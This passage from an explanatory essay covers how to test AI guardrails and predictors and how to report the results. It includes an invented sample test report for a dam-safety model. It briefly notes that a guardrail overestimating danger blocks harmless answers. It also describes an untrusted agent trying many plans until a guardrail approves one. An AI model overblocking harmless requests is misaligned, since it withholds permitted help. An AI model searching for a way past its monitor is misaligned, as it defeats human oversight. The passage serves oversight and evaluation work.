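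The gap doesn't undermine the premise that training never rewards the predictor for causing harm. The predictor's errors about the new accidents would come from how it generalises, not from an attempt to hide anything. It may also overestimate the danger, in which case the guardrail blocks harmless answers.

An overseer can conclude less from a pass if another system searches for the guardrail's mistakes. Scientist AI's guardrail may have to judge the actions of an untrusted agent, which could try many plans until the guardrail approves one. As in the chess experiments, a targeted search may find far more failures than random questioning does. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial questions from their guarantee.

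One proposal is to look for dangerous predictors directly, by training many predictors and attacking those with similar losses. Finding many dangerous ones would prove that $R$ isn't small, but the search might miss some, so finding none wouldn't prove that $R$ is small.

### What a test report should state

An overseer can judge a result only if the tester reports how they got it. Here is an invented report on a model that assesses dam safety.

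| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and type of answer | The exact version of the model; probabilities stated to four decimals, with a separate session for each question |
| Questions | 300 questions about 40 dams, with the full text; the tester chose them before seeing any answers |
| Declared relations | 410 that follow from definitions and 38 that a language model proposed; two engineers checked all 38 |
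| Search method | Column generation with an exact solver, which ran out of time after two hours |
| Lower bound on the inconsistency | 0.004, with the bets that prove it and a minimal inconsistent subset of five answers |
| Upper bound on the inconsistency | 0.012, with the worlds and weights that give the repair |
| Noise | Three wordings of each question; both bounds use the average answers, and the lower bounds for single wordings were 0.007 to 0.010 |
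| Training on the test | The developer trained the model on negations and implications, but not on these questions or wordings |

An engineer who wants to find the error can start with the five answers in the minimal subset.

Suppose the model gives one dam a 0.002 chance of failing this year, and the operator must lower the water level if the chance exceeds 0.01. A repair as large as the upper bound, 0.012, could raise the answer to 0.014, so the bound alone doesn't show that the chance is below the limit. The overseer can look up the repaired answer and calculate the range of values that the other repaired answers allow for this dam. If that range includes values above 0.01, the decision requires evidence from outside the test, such as an inspection.
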